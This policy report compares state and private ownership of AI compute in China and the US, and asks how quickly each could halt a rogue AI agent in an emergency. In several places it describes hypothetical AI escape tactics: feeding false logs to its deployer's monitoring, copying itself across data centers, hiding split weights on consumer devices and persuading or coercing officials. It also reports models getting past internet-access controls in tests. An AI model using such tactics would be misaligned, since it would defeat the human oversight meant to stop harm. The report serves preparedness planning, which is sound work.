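# State-Controlled and Private AI Compute in China and the United States: Who Can Halt It in an Emergency

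## What an emergency compute halt requires

An emergency compute halt stops a chosen part of a country's AI compute within hours or days because an AI system is causing or threatening serious harm. AI compute means the specialised chips on which firms train and run AI models, and the data centers that house them. Governments have begun to plan for AI emergencies. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order in September 2026 requesting recommendations on emergency shutdown of the most capable models, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*.

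China and the United States differ in who owns the infrastructure that would have to be switched off in a halt. The Chinese state owns the telecom carriers, the power grids and many data centers, while their American counterparts are mostly private. Whether this means Beijing could stop AI compute quickly and Washington could not depends on what a halt consists of.

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that pursues a task through many steps without a person approving each one. Suppose one is running without permission on rented servers in several data centers, some American and some Chinese, and both governments want to stop it. This is a loss of control, meaning that the system acts outside human direction and those responsible for it cannot readily stop it. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) think a power shutdown would be most wanted in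 a middling case of this sort, where the system is moderately dangerous and someone can identify the hardware it runs on. They suppose that in a civilisational emergency, officials might quickly set aside legal and organisational obstacles.

### The steps of a halt

Before an agent can be halted, someone has to notice it, and today that is mostly the company that built the model. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, is the fullest study of the problem. It finds that detection relies on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little checking by outsiders, and that a model may behave differently under test than in use. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the agent feeds false logs to the firm that deployed it, so the firm's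 monitoring shows nothing while the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations over several weeks. Real cases have been milder so far. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, research models at OpenAI got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's account, as relayed in Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, the models were operating with reduced safeguards.

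Next the authorities need an address. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list four tasks for an emergency shutdown. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and their list runs as follows:

- find the physical hardware on which the rogue system is running;
- keep the system from spreading and gathering resources;
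- prepare last-resort measures, such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid, for a system that has spread beyond data centers;
- fit circuit breakers to stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that an AI failure does not cascade through them.

Finding the hardware may be easy. The agent's internet address could lead investigators to a few data centers, which MIRI researchers consider technically straightforward to shut down. But copies may also be running on home computers or on a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and the search could then be "effectively impossible". Governments could prepare by tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centers. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to either, though they judge that chips able to report their own location lack even working prototypes. A complete register of large data centers could still miss an agent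 running on a single rented rack. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, as Colgan and colleagues stress, so the places where an agent could run are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the places that could have trained it.

Then someone must decide whether the evidence is strong enough and the harm severe enough to justify a halt. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes that the harm used to justify a measure should be roughly as large as the harm the measure would do. His class 0 covers responses up to shutting down a single facility, class 1 covers compute clusters, cloud regions and networks, and class 2 covers shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, with catastrophic side effects. He also thinks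 an incident that spreads beyond one data center will probably not stop at two or three, so moving from class 0 to class 1 is a large jump. If an agent had spread over several data centers in two countries, officials would have to decide whether to make that jump, and a wrong decision either way could do serious harm.

How to decide on a halt depends on what has gone wrong. When many AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, as trading programs do in a market crash, Gruetzemacher would let automatic circuit breakers trip and have people investigate afterwards. Against an agent that actively resists, he wants people to act in deliberate steps, with a higher authority approving each more severe step. This takes time, which the agent can use. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order the shutdown.

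An order is useful only if it goes to a person who can carry it out. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asks where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to reach them. Reaching them could well be the slowest step if the incident happens at night on servers that an AI agent rented through a reseller.

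Halt instructions may also have to take effect simultaneously. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, told the news agency AFP that if an AI were spreading self-copying malicious code, one would have to stop every copy at the same time, device by device (interview carried in Kauno diena's Lithuanian report *Pasaulyje auga nerimas*). Two governments would therefore need to agree on a time, perhaps over the incident channel, the line for serious AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026.

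After a halt is ordered, someone has to confirm that it worked. Gulf News cites August 2026 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that ending an agent's own processes may not be enough, and that emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models. For example, the newspaper notes that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment if the agent has already sent the instruction to another system. Confirming a halt therefore means checking both that the agent has stopped and whether its earlier actions are still having effects. In a halt involving both China and the United States, each government also wants to know what happened in the other's data centers.

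Finally, the halted compute has to stay off. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops the incident, from neutralisation, which removes the threat, and argues that lifting containment before neutralisation is complete would put everyone back where they started. He describes an agent that splits its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), hides the pieces on consumer devices, and leaves behind a small program that reassembles them once the news suggests that restrictions are easing. He concedes that the revived agent would need a great deal of computation and run very slowly, and the scenario remains speculative. A halt would also achieve little if the agent could open an account with another provider an hour after losing the old one, which is why the MIRI paper includes strict identity checks at cloud companies and financial services in its second task. A halt that takes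 hours to impose may have to last for weeks, while the cost to legitimate customers rises daily.

### The four chokepoints

A chokepoint is a place where one party can stop compute. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful AI systems have no single off switch because they run across many machines. However, there are four kinds of party whose cooperation could stop a given machine.

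The data-center operator runs the building, and often the machines in it, and can shut down a server, a hall or the whole site. Colgan and colleagues write that this fails when the operator is unwilling, out of reach or itself compromised. A court order could overcome unwillingness, but only after some delay. In a colocation data center, where several firms keep their own equipment in one building, the operator may control the electricity and the doors but know little about what the machines are doing.

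The cloud account is the customer record under which someone rents computing capacity. The provider can suspend one account without affecting its other customers, which makes this the most precise of the four. Suspension fails when the agent holds accounts or credentials that no human knows about, or when a copy of the agent is already running with another provider.

Cutting the power is the bluntest way to halt compute. A utility or grid operator can disconnect a site, which shuts down everything there that depends on the grid, including workloads unrelated to the emergency. But grid operators do not control power generated at the data center itself. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after their grid connection failed, and they call a cut from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

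Telecom carriers and internet exchanges, where networks meet, can cut a data center's connection to the rest of the world. The chips keep working, so this isolates the compute more than it stops it, but an isolated agent can no longer rob a bank or copy itself elsewhere. Every route has to be closed, which in the United States means reaching many private parties. Colgan and colleagues note that any missed path is a problem.

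### Ownership, authority and operation

Comparisons of China and the United States often confuse owning infrastructure, having legal authority over it and being able to operate it. An owner holds the title or the shares. Legal authority is the right to give an order that the recipient must obey. Being able to operate infrastructure means having the staff, credentials and knowledge to carry out the order.

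In the case of the rogue agent, a property company may own the building and a cloud firm the servers, while the government perhaps owns nothing. Only the cloud firm's engineers can suspend the account immediately. Feldgoise and colleagues use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of a shutdown mechanism and can execute an order, and note that this party may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. In Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case, the developer also lacks control of the agent. It licensed the underlying model to a mid-sized firm on terms that govern what the firm may build and sell but give the developer no operational control over the finished agent or the hardware.

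State ownership does not close these gaps by itself. A state that owns a telecom carrier can appoint its managers and expect them to answer its calls, but it may still not know which of the carrier's customers is hosting the agent. A private firm can have the opposite problem, where its engineers could stop the agent within a minute but its lawyers are worried about lawsuits.

Some evidence suggests that legal authority is the most often missing of the three. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 1,400 real-world AI incidents and analyzed 1,213 of them. Financial Express reports that about 80% of those 1,213 had no usable stop, and that in four out of five such cases the missing element was legal, not technical. If large emergencies resembled these incidents, any Chinese advantage would come less from owning the switches than from having settled who may order their use. But past incidents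 are a weak guide to an AI agent running uncontrolled in several data centers, where finding every copy may well be harder than finding the authority to stop it.

### Four measures of a halt

No country has carried out a full emergency compute halt, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from ownership records, laws, past shutdowns of networks and services, enforcement records, theory, the diplomatic record, and exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises run for RAND in which a mock committee of the US National Security Council faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. This report uses four measures to compare the evidence.

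The speed of a halt is the time from the first sign of trouble to the moment the last relevant machine stops, including the time spent deciding. A halt that takes four days to decide on is slow even if the order can be transmitted in minutes. Colgan and colleagues conclude that shutting down an AI agent is unlikely to work if it can re-establish itself on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order. OpenAI's stated goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which Axios reports, is an attempt to speed up shutdown by taking people out of the process. Such procedures would help on machines that OpenAI controls but would not stop a copy running elsewhere.

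Reach is the share of the relevant compute that an order or request stops. The relevant compute is whatever the agent runs on or could move to, which may be a tiny part of a country's total and may lie partly abroad. NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* reports an interview in which Helen Toner, the executive director of the Georgetown center and a former OpenAI board member, said that AI systems can run on computing power outside US jurisdiction. Reach of 95 percent would be excellent against a system that stays where it is, but it might not stop one that copies itself, because the remaining machines may be all it needs.

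An emergency halt must guard against false alarms, orders that hit the wrong machines, and forged orders. Mistakes do more harm as AI spreads through ordinary institutions because, as Papernot told AFP, cutting off computing power also stops the legitimate work that depends on it. Colgan and colleagues think an adversarial agent might also compromise the computer systems that carry a shutdown order. Gruetzemacher wants automatic breakers to disconnect the system if they fail or are tampered with. He recommends them for single facilities and at national level, where they would split up networks or restrict computing after an accidental loss of control. He considers them generally unsuitable for a widespread emergency shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure because of the harm a false positive would do.

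Visibility to the other country is how well a foreign government can see for itself that the halt has happened. MIRI researchers expect that satellite images and electricity monitoring could verify the shutdown of a chip factory, and a data center without power should be about as easy to detect. Suspending a cloud account does the least damage to bystanders, but it is also the hardest halt to see from outside because the data center keeps running. A government that chose this method would have to hand over records, and the other government would have to decide whether to believe them.

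## Who owns the networks, power and data centers

The state owns China's main network lines and power grids, but private firms own much of the compute that Chinese AI models run on. In the United States, private companies own most of the networks, grids and compute, though government-owned utilities supply power to several important data centers. If a rogue AI agent rented servers from a private Chinese cloud company, the state could use the infrastructure it owns to cut the site's power or network connection, but only the company could shut off the agent's account without disrupting everything else.

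### Networks

Three state-owned carriers, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, run both the long-distance lines between Chinese cities and the gateways that connect China to the rest of the internet. Private investors can buy shares in the carriers' listed companies, but state-owned parent groups keep control. The parent groups answer to the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which acts as shareholder for the central government. According to Sayari (2026), a company that sells corporate ownership data, SASAC directly manages about 100 major enterprises, including the three carriers, and sets their long-term plans and profit requirements.

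Private firms may sell cloud services in China, but telecom regulations reserve basic services, including running the backbone, for companies in which the state holds at least 51%. Alibaba and ByteDance therefore rent long-distance lines from China's three major carriers. Cutting off a large data center may require all three to shut down their lines, but the state is the controlling shareholder of each.

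The United States has no state-owned national carrier. AT&T, Verizon, Lumen, Zayo and other private companies own the long-distance fiber. The largest users, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, depend less on these carriers because they run private backbones between their data centers, on fiber they own or lease, and have invested in submarine cables. Data can move between two Google sites without leaving Google's network. If an agent were copying itself from one site to the other, disconnecting both from AT&T might not stop it, but Google's engineers could. The carriers would be more useful against an agent in a small data center that buys its connections from two or three of them.

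### Power

State Grid, the larger of China's two main grid companies, supplies more than 1.1 billion people in 26 provinces, regions and municipalities, according to a company profile from China Daily. China Southern Power Grid supplies Guangdong and several neighbouring provinces. China Daily's *Directory of Central SOEs* lists both among the enterprises that belong to the central government.

Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide, lists a third large grid enterprise, Inner Mongolia Power. The regional government owns it, and it supplies western Inner Mongolia, including Hohhot, where China Mobile has a large data center. A central order to cut power there would have to pass through a company that answers first to the region. According to Sayari, each of China's 31 provincial-level governments has its own SASAC, and these regional bodies have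 more discretion than the central one. That discretion covers dividends and investment, so it is only weak evidence that a province would resist an emergency order. But state ownership is divided among several governments, so officials in Beijing may have to go through regional officials to cut power.

The grid companies own the wires, while five large central generating groups, many local state firms and some private firms own most of the power plants. The wires matter more for halting a data center, because it draws on the whole grid and closing one power plant would not target it specifically. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* describes a state plan for an AI-powered dispatch system that would monitor the grid in real time and match renewable supply to data-center demand. Such a system could help officials find a large site or check that one had stopped.

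In the United States, most customers buy electricity from investor-owned utilities, which are private companies regulated by the states. Dominion Energy, for example, serves most of northern Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centers in the world. But some important sites depend on public power. Microsoft's data centers in Quincy, Washington, buy electricity from a county-owned utility district. In Memphis, the city-owned utility supplies xAI's Colossus cluster with power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned corporation.

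Regional grid operators, such as ERCOT in Texas and PJM, which covers Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, add a layer with no close Chinese counterpart. These non-profits balance supply and demand and run wholesale markets, but they own neither the power plants nor the wires. When electricity runs short, they instruct the utilities to reduce load, and the utilities open the breakers. In most of the Southeast there is no separate operator, and the utility does both jobs. Disconnecting a particular American data center therefore requires the local utility to act, even if someone else gives the order.

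### On-site power

Nearly all data centers have some on-site power that keeps running if the grid supply is cut. Typically, batteries carry the load for a few minutes until diesel generators start, and the fuel tanks commonly hold enough for a day or more.

Some new AI sites depend on the grid more than usual, and others less. Microsoft left out backup generators and batteries for the AI chips at its Atlanta site, presented in 2025, because it judged the local grid reliable enough. A power cut there would stop the chips at once. In Memphis, xAI brought in gas turbines because it wanted more electricity than the grid could deliver in time, and the large site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, also has its own gas plant. If the utility disconnected sites with their own gas power, the operators might be able to keep much of the compute running.

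Data centers that generate their own power with gas turbines still need a pipeline, so its operator could be asked to cut off the gas. In the United States the operator is usually another private company, while in China a state-owned company runs the main gas pipelines. Closing a pipeline safely takes time and may affect other customers along it, so this option seems more useful when there are days to act than when there are only minutes.

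Chinese data centers also keep diesel generators, and since 2025 the rules have allowed a wind or solar farm to supply a single large user over a dedicated line. Most of these users stay connected to the grid because wind and solar output varies. But owning the grid gives Beijing less control over a site that gets more of its power from its own sources.

### Data centers and clouds in China

All three carriers now sell cloud computing as well as network services. 东方财富网 (Eastmoney) reported in *三大运营商上半年通信业务承压 资本开支向算力倾斜* (2026) that in the first half of 2026 China Telecom's Tianyi Cloud took in 61.8 billion yuan, about 9 billion dollars, and China Mobile's computing services took in 52.9 billion. China Unicom (中國聯通, 2026) put its own computing revenue at 41.9 billion yuan. The companies define these categories differently, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Spending is shifting toward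 computing, which took 37% of Unicom's capital spending, and China Mobile's investment in its computing network rose by 71%.

The carriers own a good deal of physical infrastructure. Unicom reports more than 1.15 million standard racks, each rated at 2.5 kilowatts, or nearly 2.9 gigawatts if all of them drew full power. China Mobile says it has contracted more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centers, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), though that capacity may not all be operating yet. Many of the carriers' racks hold ordinary web servers, and many hold equipment owned by private internet firms, which have long rented space from the carriers. When a private firm's servers are in a carrier's building, the state already controls physical access and electricity, but not necessarily the cloud accounts.

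China Telecom manages more AI computing capacity than it owns. Zhang (张, 2026), in *中国电信2026年半年报*, reports that the company owns 70.8 exaflops (an exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second). Its scheduling platform, Xirang, manages more than 118.8 exaflops. Most of the difference of about 48 exaflops presumably belongs to other firms that let China Telecom run jobs on their machines. Xirang's capacity is about 5% of China's total, which was 2,185 exaflops in June 2026.

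The carriers do not own the clusters of Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other private technology firms. Guang Yang, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Tomás in *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem* that these private hyperscalers currently dominate Chinese AI. He said the carriers' AI data centers are less well used than their competitors' because they rely on Chinese chips, and moving work from CUDA, the software platform for Nvidia's chips, is slow and complicated for customers. China Telecom's report that 94% of its AI capacity is in use seems to conflict with this, but Yang gave no figures, and a company can choose what it counts as in use. If he is right, the most capable Chinese models are more likely to run on private machines than the size of the carriers would suggest.

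Private companies such as GDS and VNET also build data centers and rent them to cloud and internet companies. The Communist Party can influence all of these private firms, but the firms legally own their equipment.

A private cluster in China depends on state companies for its electricity and network connections. Suppose the agent has rented servers in one of Alibaba's data centers at Zhangbei, a county north-west of Beijing. State Grid delivers the electricity and the carriers provide the long-distance lines. If Alibaba's staff refused to act, or if nobody could trust their systems, State Grid could disconnect the site and the carriers could shut its lines.

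This is an advantage over the American arrangement, because every owner involved except Alibaba is a state company. The state could use these companies to disconnect Zhangbei, but that would also interrupt shops, payment services and other customers that use the same buildings. Officials would usually want to try suspending the agent's account first, and only Alibaba, a private company, could do that.

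### Data centers and clouds in the United States

Hyperscalers own most American AI compute. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle rent out computing capacity and use it themselves, while Meta has built mainly for its own products. All five have outside shareholders, though the founders of Google and Meta keep voting control through special shares. The federal government owns powerful supercomputers at its national laboratories, but they make up a small share of the country's AI compute.

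AI developers often own few of the machines they use. Anthropic has relied on Amazon and Google, and OpenAI on Microsoft, Oracle and others. If an agent built on an Anthropic model were running on Amazon's servers, Anthropic could cut off access to the model through its own service, but Amazon would control the machines.

Specialist AI clouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Crusoe, mainly rent out AI chips. Some have borrowed heavily to buy the chips and pledged them as security, so a bank or fund may have a legal claim on the hardware but no means of switching it off. The cloud companies may not own the buildings either. CoreWeave, for example, has put many of its chips in data centers owned by Core Scientific. It has rented out much of its capacity to Microsoft and OpenAI.

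Among the colocation landlords, Equinix and Digital Realty are real-estate investment trusts, and the investment firm Blackstone owns QTS. Tenants rent anything from a few racks to a whole building. A landlord's contracts promise uninterrupted power, so it would be reluctant to cut off a tenant if an unfamiliar official phoned and asked it to.

### The national hubs and the scheduling platforms

China's national computing hubs are regions where the state encourages data centers. The 2022 East Data, West Computing program, which aims to move computing to western provinces, designated eight hubs, including Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and the area around Beijing. Tencent, Huawei and the carriers all have data centers in the Guizhou hub. Locating a data center in a hub can bring cheaper power and faster permits, but it does not transfer ownership to the state.

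The state's attempts to link these data centers matter more for a halt. Several official systems are under construction at once:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) runs the China Computing Power Platform. It had connected ten provincial platforms by August 2025 and now monitors all 31 provincial-level regions, as Lin (林, 2026), in *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*, reported.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, and the National Data Administration have a separate platform for monitoring and scheduling. It was in trial operation in August 2026 and covered just over 60% of national computing capacity, according to HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*.
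- MIIT has also approved 17 regional nodes that assign identifiers to computing resources and match them with users.
- The national supercomputing internet pools 250,000 graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI, as Wu (2026), in *Core node of national supercomputing network goes online in Zhengzhou*, reported.

The carriers also run their own schedulers, such as Xirang. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in *Forum*, a Stanford discussion of China's latest five-year plan, that the network is meant to pool compute and send work to underused data centers, because American export controls have made chips scarce. These systems are not meant to let an official stop a chosen cluster. A scheduler decides where new jobs go, so it could refuse to place an agent's next job, but it may not be able to stop a job the agent had started by renting directly from Alibaba.

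Monitoring is further along than scheduling. Lin says computing resources used to be scattered, officials lacked a clear count of them, and monitoring data arrived late. Nationwide monitoring should help officials count the hardware and so find it in an emergency. MIIT still describes nationwide scheduling as a next step. Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks* (2026) reports that three government bodies issued a plan to 2030 in November 2026 that includes setting up a unified national platform to monitor and schedule computing, which suggests that the existing systems do not yet amount to one.

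The approved nodes may eventually collect more than the size and location of clusters. MIIT's design for them, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, includes a security system that collects real-time operating data from the machines, the platforms and the applications that use them. If it worked as designed, officials might be able to trace a suspicious workload without first asking the cloud company. However, the interconnection effort covers "public" compute, which appears to mean capacity offered to outside customers, so it may exclude clusters that ByteDance or Alibaba keep for their own models.

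MIIT wants computing tasks to move easily between organisations and locations, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Plan to Promote Computing Power Connectivity* (2025). If one account could start jobs on many companies' machines, an AI agent that gained control of that account could spread further before anyone noticed. The identifiers used to connect the machines would also make the agent's copies easier to trace, and it is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

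### The 2 trillion yuan plan

In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a plan that would put far more data centers under state operation. According to unnamed sources, the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a program to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the new data centers, and domestic suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips. Most of the money would come from government debt and state investment funds. The sources said the plan was at an early stage and its details could change.

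If it went ahead on these terms, the state would own the power, the lines, the buildings and the cloud accounts at the new sites. Officials could then choose the precise measure or the drastic one without asking a private firm. A carrier that ran the cloud would also know who its customers were, unlike one that only provides the line. Domestic chips would make hardware a little easier to find, since Huawei presumably knows where it has delivered them. Singh notes that Reuters had already reported guidance in 2025 that new data centers with any state funding should use only Chinese AI chips.

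But the 2 trillion yuan excludes spending by Alibaba, Tencent and other private firms. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear how the new network would work alongside their data centers. The plan would add state-run compute without bringing existing private clusters under state operation.

Trivium China objected the next day, in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), that the number dates from January 2025, when officials presented guidelines for national data infrastructure and projected investment of about 2 trillion yuan over five years. Trivium also calls the sum small. It comes to about 60 billion dollars a year, while Trivium expects American hyperscalers to invest some 760 billion in 2026 alone.

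Trivium is right about the number, but the two announcements may not describe the same program. Tian (田, 2025), in *国家数据基础设施建设目标确定,将带动两万亿元投资*, reports that Shen Zhulin, deputy head of the National Data Administration, attributed the 2025 figure to a preliminary industry estimate. That estimate forecast the investment that would follow in data infrastructure generally, including systems for collecting and exchanging data as well as data centers. Bloomberg's sources described a state spending plan for data centers. Either the agencies reused an old number for a narrower program, or the reports mixed the two up.

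A later official announcement gave a larger figure and a different main source of money. In July 2026, NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi said that computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan of direct investment between 2026 and 2030, and that this would rely mainly on enterprises and leave enormous room for private investors (Xinhua, *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan*, 2026). The carriers are enterprises too, so it is still unclear who will own the new data centers. But the state seems less likely to pay for and run the build-out almost alone than the June report suggested.

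MIIT's 2025 action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, already set 2028 as the target for basically connecting public compute nationwide. TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan* says, citing Bloomberg, that the $295bn plan brought the completion of the national network forward from 2030 to 2028. Bloomberg gave 2028 as the goal for connecting scattered data centers but did not say that the date had been moved. The 2030 date belongs to the Six Networks, a wider infrastructure program that also covers water, electricity and logistics, so the reported acceleration probably comes from comparing two different targets.

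### From the owner to the switch

Ownership records can show whom to contact in an emergency. In China, they quickly identify a grid company, a carrier and, for many of the most capable clusters, a private cloud firm. In the United States, finding the right company can take longer, even at a well-known site. At Abilene, Crusoe developed the data center with outside investors' money on a campus owned by Lancium. Oracle leases the buildings and runs the servers, and OpenAI uses them. Oracle could stop a program running there, but the investors could not. Crusoe might be able to cut the electricity.

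Neither country's records show what an emergency team would need to know next, such as which customer is using a given server and who is on duty there overnight.

Who would act, and how fast, depends on the people involved and their instructions. A manager at a state carrier might obey an order at once, or might wait for a superior's written approval because stopping a large customer by mistake could end a career. An engineer at a private firm might similarly wait for its lawyers. Ownership is some guide to which of these people a government can dismiss, but a very poor guide to what they would do in the first hour.

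## How many organisations a halt would have to reach

Halting AI chips in an emergency may mean reaching more organisations in China than in the United States. A handful of American companies own most of America's AI compute, while China's smaller stock includes about a hundred local data centers with many different owners. The common picture, in which Beijing gives one order while Washington telephones hundreds of private companies, is roughly right for power and network lines. Each extra organisation is another chance for an order to arrive late, reach the wrong person or be refused.

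### National shares

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. To qualify, a system had to sit on one campus, use chips suited to AI training and, when it began operating, have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. The researchers found candidates through automated Google searches, company announcements and existing lists, then looked up each one's chips, owner and location by hand.

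The United States hosted about 75% of the computing performance in this dataset, and China 15%. Companies owned 40% of the worldwide total in 2019 and 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20%. These ownership figures are worldwide, so they do not show how much of China's compute is private.

The dataset covers only 10–20% of existing capacity. Pilz and colleagues think its distribution is broadly representative, but some companies disclose more than others. Google, for example, uses its own AI chips (TPUs) in-house and publishes little about where they are. Any TPUs missing from the dataset would make the US share look smaller than it is. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) also gives a US share of about 75% in 2025, but it appears to use the same data, so it is not an independent check.

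Epoch AI, a research institute that also hosts this dataset, has since tried another method. It estimates how many AI chips manufacturers have sold, then uses company accounts and analysts' estimates to assign them to buyers. It measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many calculations per second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that the five largest American hyperscalers held over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and all Chinese companies together just over 5%.

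Pilz and colleagues put China's share at 15% and Epoch AI puts it at 5%, partly because the first counted large systems by location and the second counted recorded chip sales by owner. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad, and estimates about 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That would be about 14% of a world total of 20 million. The recorded chips are the best starting point for counting organisations that could receive an order, though they leave out machines that the authorities would also want to stop.

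### The American owners

Google holds about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together held 71% of that total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives about 852,000 H100e for CoreWeave, the largest specialist AI cloud, and 550,000 for xAI.

These figures allow a tally of how many owners a halt would have to reach, if one makes some assumptions:

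- The world total is 20 million H100e, of which Chinese companies own 1 million.
- A company's chips count as American wherever they are, because Epoch AI does not break ownership down by location.
- Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle divide their joint 46% of the world total in proportion to their estimated shares of Nvidia's data-center sales in 2025, about 21%, 13%, 9% and 7.5%. This understates Amazon, which also makes its own chips.
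- The owners that Epoch AI could not identify, with about 17% of the world total, are either all foreign or all American. The truth lies somewhere between.

| Owner | Million H100e | Cumulative share if unidentified owners are foreign | Cumulative share if they are American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 32% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 3.8 | 57% | 46% |
| Meta | 2.4 | 72% | 59% |
| Amazon | 1.6 | 82% | 68% |
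| Oracle | 1.4 | 91% | 75% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 96% | 79% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 100% | 82% |

On the favourable assumption, two companies cover half of American compute, four cover 80% and five cover 90%. On the unfavourable one, three cover half and seven cover 80%, but reaching 90% would probably take many more. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialist clouds in America and Europe combined. If that is true of compute, those 15 have less than 852,000 H100e between them. Adding them and Tesla, which reported 120,000, to the seven would bring the total to only about 87%. A halt aiming at 90% would then have to reach more than 23 organisations, unless this count has missed a large owner.

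The 17% is also the least reliable part of the estimate. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April correction that removed about 1 million H100e from the unidentified group, which had mistakenly included some of Oracle's chips. Some of the remaining chips belong to clouds in countries such as France and Singapore, and smugglers have probably taken others to China.

The American list may grow as more companies acquire their own chips. Anthropic has ordered TPUs for its own use, and Epoch AI interprets a remark by the chip designer Broadcom as a target of one gigawatt in 2026, or roughly 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100e each, that would be about 1.4 million H100e, as much as the tally's estimate for Oracle at the end of 2025.

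The owners on this list do not control every machine they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Meta rents compute from Google and CoreWeave, and that Microsoft rents from smaller clouds and then lets its own customers use the machines.

### China's local data centers

China's AI boom led to proposals for more than 500 data-center projects in 2023 alone, according to a KZ Consulting count in Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, and at least 150 were operating by late 2024. The date of the 500 proposals is uncertain, as TechSpot places them in 2023 and 2024 together and Sixth Tone between late 2023 and early 2024. Local authorities promoted the projects to help their economies, and the backers included state-owned companies, government-linked funds and private investors.

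Many of the data centres found few customers. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) cites reports in Chinese media that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. AIwire, Tom's Hardware and TechSpot all draw on one investigation, by Caiwei Chen for MIT Technology Review, so their agreement adds little evidence. Chen's sources also described companies that used AI projects to obtain cheap land or subsidised electricity and never meant to earn much from computing.

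The most detailed count comes from Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025). Strider sells business intelligence, and SCSP is an American non-profit that works on technological competition with China. They found 207 Chinese-owned AI data centers announced before March 2025, 106 of which were at least partly operating. They also identified 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers: 228 companies, 77 government bodies and 13 universities or research institutes. Including parent companies, the total is 856.

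A halt would not need to reach all 318 organisations, because a supplier may be unable to stop anything. But a single site can involve several organisations. For example, two state-owned companies and Huawei jointly set up the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center.

Strider and SCSP searched for sites that Chinese sources describe as "intelligence computing centers" or "supercomputing centers", or as places used for machine learning. The search may well have missed clusters that ByteDance or Alibaba built for their own models, and capacity figures suggest that it did miss some compute. The 94 operating sites whose capacity Strider and SCSP found total about 350 exaflops. They also cite an estimate by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur that China has 725 exaflops of AI compute in all, which leaves about 375 exaflops elsewhere.

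Epoch AI puts every Chinese owner in one category, so a Chinese tally requires much stronger assumptions than the American one. If the other 375 exaflops belonged to just eight organisations, and each of the 94 sites had its own operator, those eight would account for about 52% of the total. The eight assumed here are the three state-owned carriers, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei.

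The number needed beyond that depends on how unequal the local sites are. If all 94 were the same size, a halt would have to reach about 63 organisations to cover 80% of the compute, and 83 to cover 90%. If the second-largest site were half the size of the largest, the third-largest a third the size of the largest, and so on, the numbers would fall to 19 and 41.

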